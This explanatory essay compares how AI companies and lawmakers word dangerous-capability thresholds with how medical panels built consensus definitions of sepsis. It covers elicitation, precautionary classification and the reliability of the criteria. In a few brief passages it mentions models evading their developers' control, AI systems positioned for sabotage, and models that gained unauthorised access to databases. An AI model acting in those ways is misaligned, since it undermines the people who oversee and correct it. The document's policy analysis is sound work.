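# Defining dangerous AI capability thresholds by expert consensus: lessons from medical definitions

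## What a capability threshold is and what medicine means by a consensus definition

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that triggers extra safeguards or other duties when an AI model reaches it. Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models write these thresholds into safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the abilities they regard as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Typical entries are the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to break into computer systems. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the model evaluator METR, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

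In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached one of these thresholds, the level of cyber ability that the company calls Critical. It paused some work and slowed the model down, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On September 1, after more testing, the company concluded that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model the company had placed at this level, and the placement required stronger safeguards. Yet two competent evaluators could easily differ over how many systems are "many" and what makes one "well-protected".

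Lawmakers have started to build on these company policies. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, developers design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar ones. The arrangement leaves companies much of the say over what counts as dangerous.

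### Why ability, and not harm or size

The obvious way to limit harm would be to set a risk threshold, which is a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm. Older industries already have them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI version might cap the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage.

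Checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is harder than writing the threshold down. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that aviation regulators work from accident data and failure modes that engineers understand well, and that AI has no comparable history.

By contrast, anyone with the records can add up training compute, the amount of computation used to make a model, and developers can forecast it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and an American executive order, since rescinded, set reporting duties at 10<sup>26</sup>. But compute is a poor measure of what a particular model can do. Better algorithms let developers build capable models with less of it, so a fixed threshold misses some dangerous models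 and includes large harmless ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the compute used in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, as a good example of a proxy gone wrong. It adds that a model trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general tests, so simply replacing compute with an average benchmark score could also miss dangerous models.

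Koessler and colleagues describe compute as a rough proxy for ability, and ability as a better but still imperfect proxy for risk. Ability is imperfect because many abilities are dual-use. A model that helps chemists find new medicines might also help terrorists find new toxins. Evaluators can test for that ability before anyone has misused it, but risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared, which the test doesn't measure. The same ability could therefore pose an intolerable risk one year and a manageable one a few years later.

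They recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is too much, then trace how a model could contribute to the harm, and then work out the level of capability at which the estimated risk passes the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company or regulator bases day-to-day decisions mainly on it.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to respond to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents supported using capability thresholds to signal that a model needs more safeguards (an average of 1.21) and were nearly indifferent about having compute thresholds at all (0.28). They weakly supported deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.54), but respondents from private companies averaged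 −0.08, while everyone else averaged 0.70. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea in the first place, so some of the support may come from the survey's framing.

A red line is stricter than a capability threshold because it marks an ability that no model should have, whatever its safeguards. The best-known list of red lines comes from a March 2024 meeting of Western and Chinese scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and includes the ability to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. Under OpenAI's capability threshold, Astra's cyber ability meant that its release required stronger safeguards, but a red line at the same level of ability would have ruled out releasing it.

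"Capability threshold" has two meanings, and Schuett and colleagues warn that the term may confuse people. Some practitioners mean an ability together with the safeguards that would be adequate for it, so a very able model behind strong enough safeguards has not exceeded the threshold. Others mean the ability alone, so the same model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are the response. The second meaning is better suited to a consensus definition, because whether a model can do something and whether its safeguards are adequate are separate questions. They call for different evidence and probably different experts, and a panel that tried to settle both in one definition would make its job much harder.

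### Why medicine needs panels

The experts in that survey also leaned towards having panels set thresholds, with members from government, industry, academia and civil society (1.08). Medicine has used panels in this way for decades, though with a narrower membership, because many conditions have no definitive test.

Sepsis, for example, is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues and organs. It is a syndrome, meaning that doctors recognise it by a cluster of signs rather than a single fault. Physicians described it more than 2,000 years ago, but it still has no "gold standard", as Angus, Seymour and colleagues note in *A Framework for the Development and Interpretation of Different Sepsis Definitions*. More exactly, it lacks a reference standard, which is an independent and more trusted way of telling who has the condition. An X-ray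 can serve as the reference standard for a broken leg. With sepsis, doctors often have to judge whether there is even an infection. Laboratory cultures come back positive in only 30 to 40 percent of cases, according to Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*.

Hospitals still need a yes or no answer on whether a patient has sepsis. A doctor has to decide whether to start urgent treatment, a researcher has to decide which patients can enter a drug trial, and billing staff have to enter a code, which health authorities then count. Sepsis accounted for more than $20 billion of American hospital costs in 2011, about 5 percent of the total, so it matters how cases are classified. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues list favourable payment rules among the likely reasons some countries report more sepsis than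 they used to.

Until 1992 doctors had no agreed terms for the presence or severity of sepsis, and researchers struggled to compare case numbers or treatment results across studies, as *Differences in reported sepsis incidence according to study design* recounts. The remedy was a consensus definition. A panel of specialists agrees on what the condition is and which signs count, publishes both, and relies on the profession to adopt them. The panel may reach agreement through discussion, open votes or the Delphi method, in which members rate proposals anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Sepsis has had three such panels, which met in 1991, in 2001 and from 2014 to 2015.

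A consensus definition is partly a convention, not simply a boundary that a panel discovers in nature, and people can reasonably want different conventions for different purposes. In a sociological study of the three sepsis conferences, Carmel and Jacobi (2023) found that clinicians, laboratory scientists, regulators and drug companies applied different and often conflicting standards of what made a category useful. The category "severe sepsis" seemed valuable in 1991 but redundant by 2016. Anyone convening a panel on dangerous AI should expect similar conflicts.

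### Concepts and criteria

Sepsis specialists distinguish between saying what sepsis is and saying how to spot it. The conceptual definition now in force is "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". No nurse can measure a dysregulated host response. For that a hospital needs an operational definition, a set of observable criteria and a rule for combining them. The 1991 panel's version was an infection plus at least two of four signs:

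- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- fast breathing, or low carbon dioxide in the blood
- an abnormal white blood cell count

Each number in the list is a cut-off, the point on a continuous measure at which a case starts to count.

The same panel was less exact about septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, which it described as low blood pressure that persists despite "adequate" fluids. It didn't specify how low the pressure had to be or how much fluid was adequate, so researchers used different blood pressure measures, cut-offs and amounts of fluid. As a result, the death rates they reported differed widely.

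AI thresholds mostly resemble that description of septic shock. For example, one common threshold is that a model is too dangerous if it would significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. The concept is clear enough, but to apply it, an evaluator has to decide who counts as a novice, which step of the work to test, what the novice may use instead of the model, and how large the gain must be. The field calls this gain uplift, meaning what a person can do with the model beyond what the same person can do with other available tools. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that company thresholds often leave it unclear whether they concern the model's raw ability or the model in a particular setting, and whether the user is a novice or an expert. Evaluators who make different assumptions on these points may reach opposite verdicts on the same model without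 either making a mistake.

### Reliable, valid, or neither

That is a failure of reliability. A definition is reliable if independent judges who apply it to the same case reach the same verdict, and valid if the verdict corresponds to what they care about. A definition can have either property without the other, though people often confuse the two.

Agreeing on a patient's signs is not the same as agreeing that the patient has sepsis. Two nurses with working thermometers will agree on whether a patient's temperature is above 38°C, but many hospital patients meet the 1991 criteria without ever developing an infection or coming to harm. The criteria were also less reliable than the thermometers. *Robustness of sepsis-3 criteria in critically ill patients* notes that small changes in when and how often staff took the measurements could alter the diagnosis.

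In the weapon example, the threshold could be a pass mark on a written biology exam. Any two evaluators who give a model the same exam under the same conditions should get nearly the same score, but a model could pass and still be of little use to a novice whose cultures keep dying. Alternatively, experienced virologists could question the model for a week and judge how much it would help. They might assess the real danger more accurately but disagree with one another about it. Much of the difficulty in writing thresholds comes from this trade-off between consistent results and an accurate assessment of danger, and the exam is tempting because its results look tidy.

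Two numbers describe how well a definition sorts cases once a reference standard exists. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the definition catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out:

- sensitivity = true cases caught ÷ all true cases
- specificity = non-cases left out ÷ all non-cases

In intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand, 1 in 8 patients with an infection and newly failing organs showed fewer than two of the four signs. If all those patients truly had sepsis, the 1991 criteria identified seven out of eight, a sensitivity of about 88 percent. *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome in Sepsis-3* calls the criteria highly sensitive but not very specific. However, many of the patients they missed had long illnesses, and a significant number died. The 88 percent figure also depends on defining sepsis as infection plus organ failure,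 which is itself a choice.

Loosening a definition usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. If one sign were enough to diagnose sepsis, doctors would miss fewer septic patients but treat more people unnecessarily. For an AI threshold, a missed case is a dangerous model released under ordinary safeguards, and a false alarm is a harmless model held back. Nobody can yet calculate either rate, because that would require a set of models already known to be dangerous or safe.

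### What the comparison offers, and where it strains

Medicine offers AI developers and regulators a well-developed method for turning a vague worry into a rule that different people apply the same way, along with a long record of where that method goes wrong. The final step, checking the definition against outcomes, is the hardest to transfer. The latest sepsis panel tested whether its proposed criteria identified the patients who went on to die, using the records of 148,907 people with suspected infection in one Pennsylvania hospital system and then data on more than 700,000 patients elsewhere. A similar check is harder for AI thresholds because there are few frontier models and the disasters the thresholds are meant to prevent have not happened.

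Scott Singer, Bateman and colleagues report that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases, which gives a panel on cyber thresholds real incidents to study. They also note that policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm. A panel on biological weapons cannot wait for deaths to test its threshold, whereas the sepsis definition was tested against deaths that would have occurred whether or not anyone counted them.

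## How AI capability thresholds are worded today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind worry about much the same dangers, but they word their thresholds so differently that a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has separate thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons, for novel ones, for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and for automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has two levels in each area, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones.

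Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover lesser but still significant risks at a lower level of ability.

The table condenses the main thresholds. The Google DeepMind column follows the wording of version 3.0, from September 2025.

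| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in reference scenarios, adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
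| Novel biological weapons | Can replace scarce world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new agent from start to finish without a person | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them against "reasonably hardened" targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
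| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: is worth a very good mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher, against a 2024 baseline. Critical: is a superhuman research agent, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Has sped up AI progress substantially from historical rates, or can replace any AI research team at Google at similar cost |

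### Biology

The three companies describe different people. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a computer science graduate would qualify. OpenAI's novice has a basic *relevant* technical background, which might exclude that graduate. Google DeepMind describes its actors by their resources, not their knowledge, so a microbiologist with a doctorate and no money fits its description without being a novice. Evaluators who recruited volunteers to match each description would get three different groups, and probably three different results.

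None of the companies says how much help is too much. If 10 percent of novices complete a laboratory task without a model and 15 percent complete it with one, the success rate rises by half, or five percentage points. The threshold's wording would allow one evaluator to reasonably call that increase significant and another to call it modest.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Anthropic suggests a baseline for novel weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but states none for known weapons. If evaluators used the tools available at the time of each test as the baseline, they would find that a new model adds little, because people can already use other capable models. A series of models could then each add a little and never cross the threshold, even though the last was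 far more dangerous than the first. A fixed year avoids this problem, but evaluators then have to work out what a novice could have done without tools that everyone now uses.

Google considers rival models at a later stage, when it decides whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable. If similar models already available are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google regards the risk added by its own release as probably low.

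The companies also differ on severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats as an example. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale". Its level also refers to "additional expected harm", which makes it close to a risk threshold, so test results alone cannot show whether a model has reached it.

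The wording of Anthropic's known-weapons threshold is hard to apply. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it acknowledged in the system card, the testing report published with a new model, that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold. Evaluators can't test this directly by asking graduates to build a weapon, so they combine knowledge tests, expert opinion and trials of harmless laboratory work, then judge what this evidence implies about the real task.

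The novel-weapons threshold had a different fault. Anthropic wrote that many existing models would already meet the threshold if it were read literally. At the time, it concerned assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company policies. Scientists use models to search the literature, write code and work out why an experiment failed, so almost any good model helps such a team with something. Unlike Anthropic's staff, an outside evaluator could not rely on what the company had meant and had to go by the wording alone.

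Anthropic replaced that wording in May and called the change a clarification. The model must now be able to stand in for specialists who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide. Footnotes describe its users as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and compare the weapon's effects with those of COVID-19. This is the most detailed biology threshold at any of the three companies, but it does not specify how often the team would have to succeed.

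The threshold is also laborious to test. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the specialists. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, this finding depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for the threshold that the reviewers knew of, an RNA design task, dated from May. Clearer wording helps evaluators agree on what to look for, but the best judges of whether a model can replace a few hundred specialists are likely to be those specialists themselves.

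### Cyber

In April 2026, two companies had models of comparable cyber ability, but only one had a threshold for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated company network that an attacker can take over only by completing 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. This is limited evidence that Mythos Preview is more capable, because two equally capable models would show a gap at least that wide by chance about one time in six.

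OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cyber. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that level requires security controls and, for release outside the company, safeguards against misuse. Mythos Preview had done at least as well on the network, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic still chose to keep it from general release and offered it to a limited group of organisations for defensive work. A less cautious company with the same policy could have released the model without violating that policy.

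Anyone who compared the two models by the thresholds they had crossed would have concluded that GPT-5.5 was more dangerous at hacking, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for its model to cross, much as a hospital with no code for sepsis would report no cases. Anthropic's current policy still has no cyber threshold. The company says it limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and deals with other concerns elsewhere, for example in its rules for users. That may be reasonable, but it makes Anthropic's thresholds hard to compare with those of other companies.

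### How hard evaluators must try

In the same test, whether GPT-5.5 "can" succeed depends on how many attempts it gets. An evaluator who gave it a single attempt would most likely have recorded a failure. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 percent. An attacker who can keep trying without being caught would care about the 89 percent figure.

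Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. They may give the model more attempts, more computing power, or better tools, or test a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. METR compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that seven addressed elicitation.

OpenAI aims to approximate what the attacker it has in mind could get out of the model, and it tests versions that rarely refuse. Google aims to use "appropriate" computing power and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. It says its tests should be conservative because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out an ability than the company puts into assessing it. It makes an exception for AI research because it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed that up. In that area,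 it may also rely on evidence of its own progress.

Anthropic's first policy was more exact. It set 1 percent of compute as a standard for elicitation and required a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped both in 2024, saying that such methods can go out of date and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. It now says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. This flexibility is understandable when tests become outdated within months, but two teams can agree on a threshold's wording and still disagree about whether a model has passed it because one team tried harder to elicit the model's capabilities.

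### AI that speeds up AI research

Most of the numbers are in the thresholds for automated research. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation.

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as twice the rate of progress, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at the baseline. Its worked example starts with a year in which developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold gain:

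- one year at the baseline rate: 3 × 3 = 9
- one year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the rate is therefore much more than doubling the gain. It also differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because progress depends on other inputs such as compute.

To meet the threshold, progress must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen, without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress and AI brought it back to the old pace, AI would have doubled progress compared with a world without it, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic wants to catch the start of a loop in which better AI keeps speeding up AI research, and progress that has only returned to its old pace might not accelerate. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

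OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger acceleration. One of its two tests is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled a company's speed, the company would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's speed test, although it might have reached OpenAI's High level long before. Google DeepMind's term "substantially" could fit either company's standard.

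Evaluators still have to use judgment when a threshold includes a number. Anthropic can count a doubling that it either observes or expects, and it need only be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of it. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*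 (2026) had already found it plausible that models from July had crossed the threshold.

In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached an earlier form of this threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than the company would like. The doubling rule gives evaluators a cut-off, but they still need an agreed way to measure progress and an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

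### Acting before there is a verdict

When a company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it can apply the threshold's safeguards without deciding whether the model has crossed it. This is called a precautionary classification. Anthropic made one for biological risks with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent that July. More recently, Anthropic wrote that it "treats" Claude Opus 5 as having the abilities in its known-weapons threshold.

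A precautionary classification reverses the burden of proof. Safeguards apply until someone shows that the model falls short of the threshold, whereas normally they apply only after evaluators find evidence that the model is dangerous. Doctors similarly give antibiotics to a patient with suspected sepsis before the laboratory cultures come back, because waiting could be deadly and needless treatment does limited harm.

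OpenAI's Astra went through both stages. OpenAI published its first warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on August 7, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, and reached a verdict 25 days later. Until then, it treated the model as possibly Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it monitored Astra whenever the model was used with tools and required its strictest security for work involving the model. A significant number of research jobs stayed on hold until they met the new standard. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the use it covered.

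OpenAI also had to decide part of the response as it went. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the 2025 framework did not yet specify the safeguards for Critical models. In August the company said it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework.

As a precaution, Google sets alert thresholds that are meant to go off when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. Google then examines how close the model is. If it finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the level, it may move the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards. This is sensible when a test has become too easy, but outsiders would need to see Google's reasoning to know whether it moved the threshold because of this or because the alert was inconvenient.

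The drawback of precaution is that the real cut-off depends on how uncertain the evaluators are. If two companies have equally capable models, the one with good tests may be able to show that its model falls below the threshold and release it under ordinary safeguards, while the one with poor tests has to apply stronger safeguards. A company with poor tests could also trust them too much. None of the three frameworks gives a probability below which a danger counts as ruled out. When a company leaves the question open, as OpenAI did with Astra, nobody learns from the case whether the threshold works.

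### Legal triggers

Lawmakers have mostly tied duties to things that are easier to measure than capabilities. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds a set threshold, though a developer can argue that its model is an exception.

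The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. Signatories must set measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, with at least one tier beyond what the model can already do. The Code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company with no cyber threshold in its own policy therefore still needs a cyber tier to comply with the Code. Anthropic states that it handles such legal requirements in separate documents. Each company decides where to put its tiers. The Code's description of weapons risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", and the word "significantly" also causes problems in the company policies.

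California's SB 53 applies to frontier models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

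- expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

These figures are far below OpenAI's "thousands" of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California's law but fall short of severe harm in OpenAI's framework. The law defines the harm in numbers, but it leaves each developer to decide what level of AI capability could lead to it.

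New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The law takes effect in January 2027.

The federal government has no binding threshold. *The strongest AI bills yet* (from the news outlet Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. A regulator would need a working definition of "dangerous" to use that power. Reuters reported the same month that six companies had promised the White House they would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors will find it hard to check a company's judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold if two careful people can interpret the threshold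 differently.

### Outside gradings

Outside reviewers have rated the frameworks poorly. Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8 and 35 percent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had set a quantitative limit on the risk they would accept or specified the level of capability at which they would pause development.

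The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C in its December 2025 index. Those grades cover each company's safety work as a whole, so they are less informative about the thresholds. Anthropic and Google have replaced their frameworks since both assessments.

The newer texts may not score higher. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the new public risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on the company's own account. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice, but it worried that other companies would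 use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Few of the thresholds include numbers. Anthropic's doubling of progress and OpenAI's one-fifth of the time both concern AI research. For biology and cyber, none of the three companies specifies what success rate or size of uplift would cross the threshold, even though people could die if an evaluator misjudges a model in either area. A grader can give a company credit for stating such a number, but finding out whether evaluators would then agree requires separate teams to apply the same threshold to the same model.

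## Turning a concept into criteria that can be checked

Two teams can apply the same threshold to the same model only if they agree beforehand on what to look for and how to combine their findings. The latest sepsis panel (Singer and colleagues) could not measure a "dysregulated host response" directly, so it instead used an increase of two or more points in the SOFA score, which measures the organ damage that the response is supposed to cause. The score rates each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, with higher numbers for worse failure.

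Angus and colleagues, six of whom sat on that panel, set out how to make this kind of substitution openly. They recommend four steps:

1. State the epistemic basis: what sort of thing the definition describes, and how anyone could know it is there.
2. Agree on the terms.
3. State what the criteria are for.
4. Decide how to judge whether the criteria are useful for that purpose, then test them.

A panel that skips the first step may argue about cut-offs when its members disagree about what they are measuring. *Sepsis Subclasses* (DeMerle, Angus and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from attempts to divide sepsis into types. Researchers have identified a highly inflamed type, but some patients with pancreatitis or severe blood loss may look similar, so it may be a general reaction to serious injury rather than a type of sepsis.

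It is similarly unclear whether the ability to help with a biological weapon is a distinct ability or a bundle of ordinary skills, such as reading papers closely and working out why an experiment failed. If it is a bundle, it will grow as models improve in general, and no natural gap will separate dangerous models from safe ones. Sepsis presents the same problem, as Angus and colleagues note that patients' values on most possible criteria do not fall into clearly separate groups.

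Ambiguous terms can also cause disputes over whether a model meets a criterion. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out that "vulnerability research", which means finding security flaws in software, could count as one capability or as several, one for each type of flaw. A model that excels at finding one type of flaw but fails at the rest might cross a threshold under one reading but not the other.

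For the last step, Angus and colleagues list six qualities. The table adds a possible AI counterpart for each.

| Quality | In medicine | For an AI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The criteria give the same result on retesting, between raters, over time and across settings | Two teams test the same model and reach the same verdict |
| Content validity | The criteria look right to people who know the condition | Specialists agree that the test covers the hard parts of the task |
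| Construct validity | The criteria measure what they are meant to measure | Models that score well really do help novices |
| Criterion validity | The criteria compare well with existing standards | A cheap test agrees with a costly, more trusted one |
| Measurement burden | Cost, safety and complexity | Experts' time, computing cost and any hazard in the test itself |
| Timeliness | Results arrive in time for decisions about care | Results arrive before the company releases the model |

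### One condition, several sets of criteria

No set of criteria does well on all six, so the panel has to know the purpose before it decides what to give up. *Application of a Framework to Assess the Usefulness of Alternative Sepsis Criteria* (Seymour, Coopersmith and colleagues, 2016) sets out what each use requires. Doctors at the bedside need criteria that are quick, cheap and accurate. Officials who count cases across hospitals can wait for data, but they need every hospital to count in the same way. Researchers running a drug trial have to enrol patients promptly and fairly consistently, but they can afford expensive tests.

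Seymour and colleagues then compared criteria designed for bedside care, surveillance and audit, using the records of 396,241 patients at 12 hospitals. The number of cases differed fourfold and the death rate threefold. The bedside criteria, based on vital signs and routine laboratory tests, identified the most patients, with the lowest death rate. The audit criteria, based on discharge information, identified the fewest, with the highest death rate. Neither set was wrong, because a doctor wants to catch patients early, when many will still recover, and an auditor wants cases that nobody will dispute.

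American agencies therefore keep separate criteria. *How is Sepsis Defined?* lists one set for surveillance, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and another for auditing hospitals, from the agency that runs Medicare. Even the latest panel produced two sets for clinical use. Because the SOFA score needs laboratory results, the panel added a quick version for ambulances, emergency departments and ordinary wards. It uses three signs that staff can check at the bedside: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

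Problems arise when people use criteria for a purpose they don't suit. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* compared the consensus criteria with a reference set of labelled cases. The criteria had a specificity of about 92 percent but a sensitivity of only about 55 percent for detecting when sepsis began, mainly because they flagged patients late or never. They are therefore a poor choice for researchers who want to recognise sepsis early.

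Readers can also mistake a difference in criteria for a difference in how often something occurs. In 2003 Colorado reported 2,947 cases of West Nile illness and Nebraska reported 1,942, while neighbouring Kansas reported 91. According to *Advances in Patient Safety* (2005), Colorado and Nebraska counted patients with a feverish illness and Kansas did not.

AI companies and regulators have at least as many purposes. While a model is in training, staff need a cheap test they can repeat often, and they can tolerate false alarms that only lead to a closer look. Before release, they can use slower tests with human experts. A regulator who wants to compare companies needs them all to run the same test, even if each company has a better one of its own.

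Gekker and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to start from the decision that the result will inform, then identify who might do harm and how, which abilities would make the critical difference, and at what level those abilities become dangerous. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure where they work. These insiders already know their own network, so the system's ability to help them move between machines unnoticed matters much more than its skill at researching a target from outside.

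The same paper requires three properties of a capability threshold:

- Evaluators can measure it without too much trouble.
- It corresponds closely to the threat, so there is a good reason to think that a model above it makes the harm more likely.
- It is easy to resolve, meaning that experts who see the results agree on whether the model has crossed it.

Gekker and colleagues call the last property crucial, and they want people to settle disagreements about the threshold while designing the test. Once a company knows that a model it hopes to release is near the threshold, it has a reason to dispute vague wording. One threshold Gekker and colleagues suggest is that the system's code would evade standard security products "with high probability". Someone would still have to list the products and choose a number before this could be checked.

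The British government has recommended a similar standard, under which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met a threshold. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) quotes this guidance and argues that company thresholds are too loosely worded to satisfy it. Pistillo would replace them with precursory capabilities, which are smaller skills that a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. Companies could reach a first consensus through the Frontier Model Forum, and standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization would then turn it into a formal list that safety frameworks and laws could cite.

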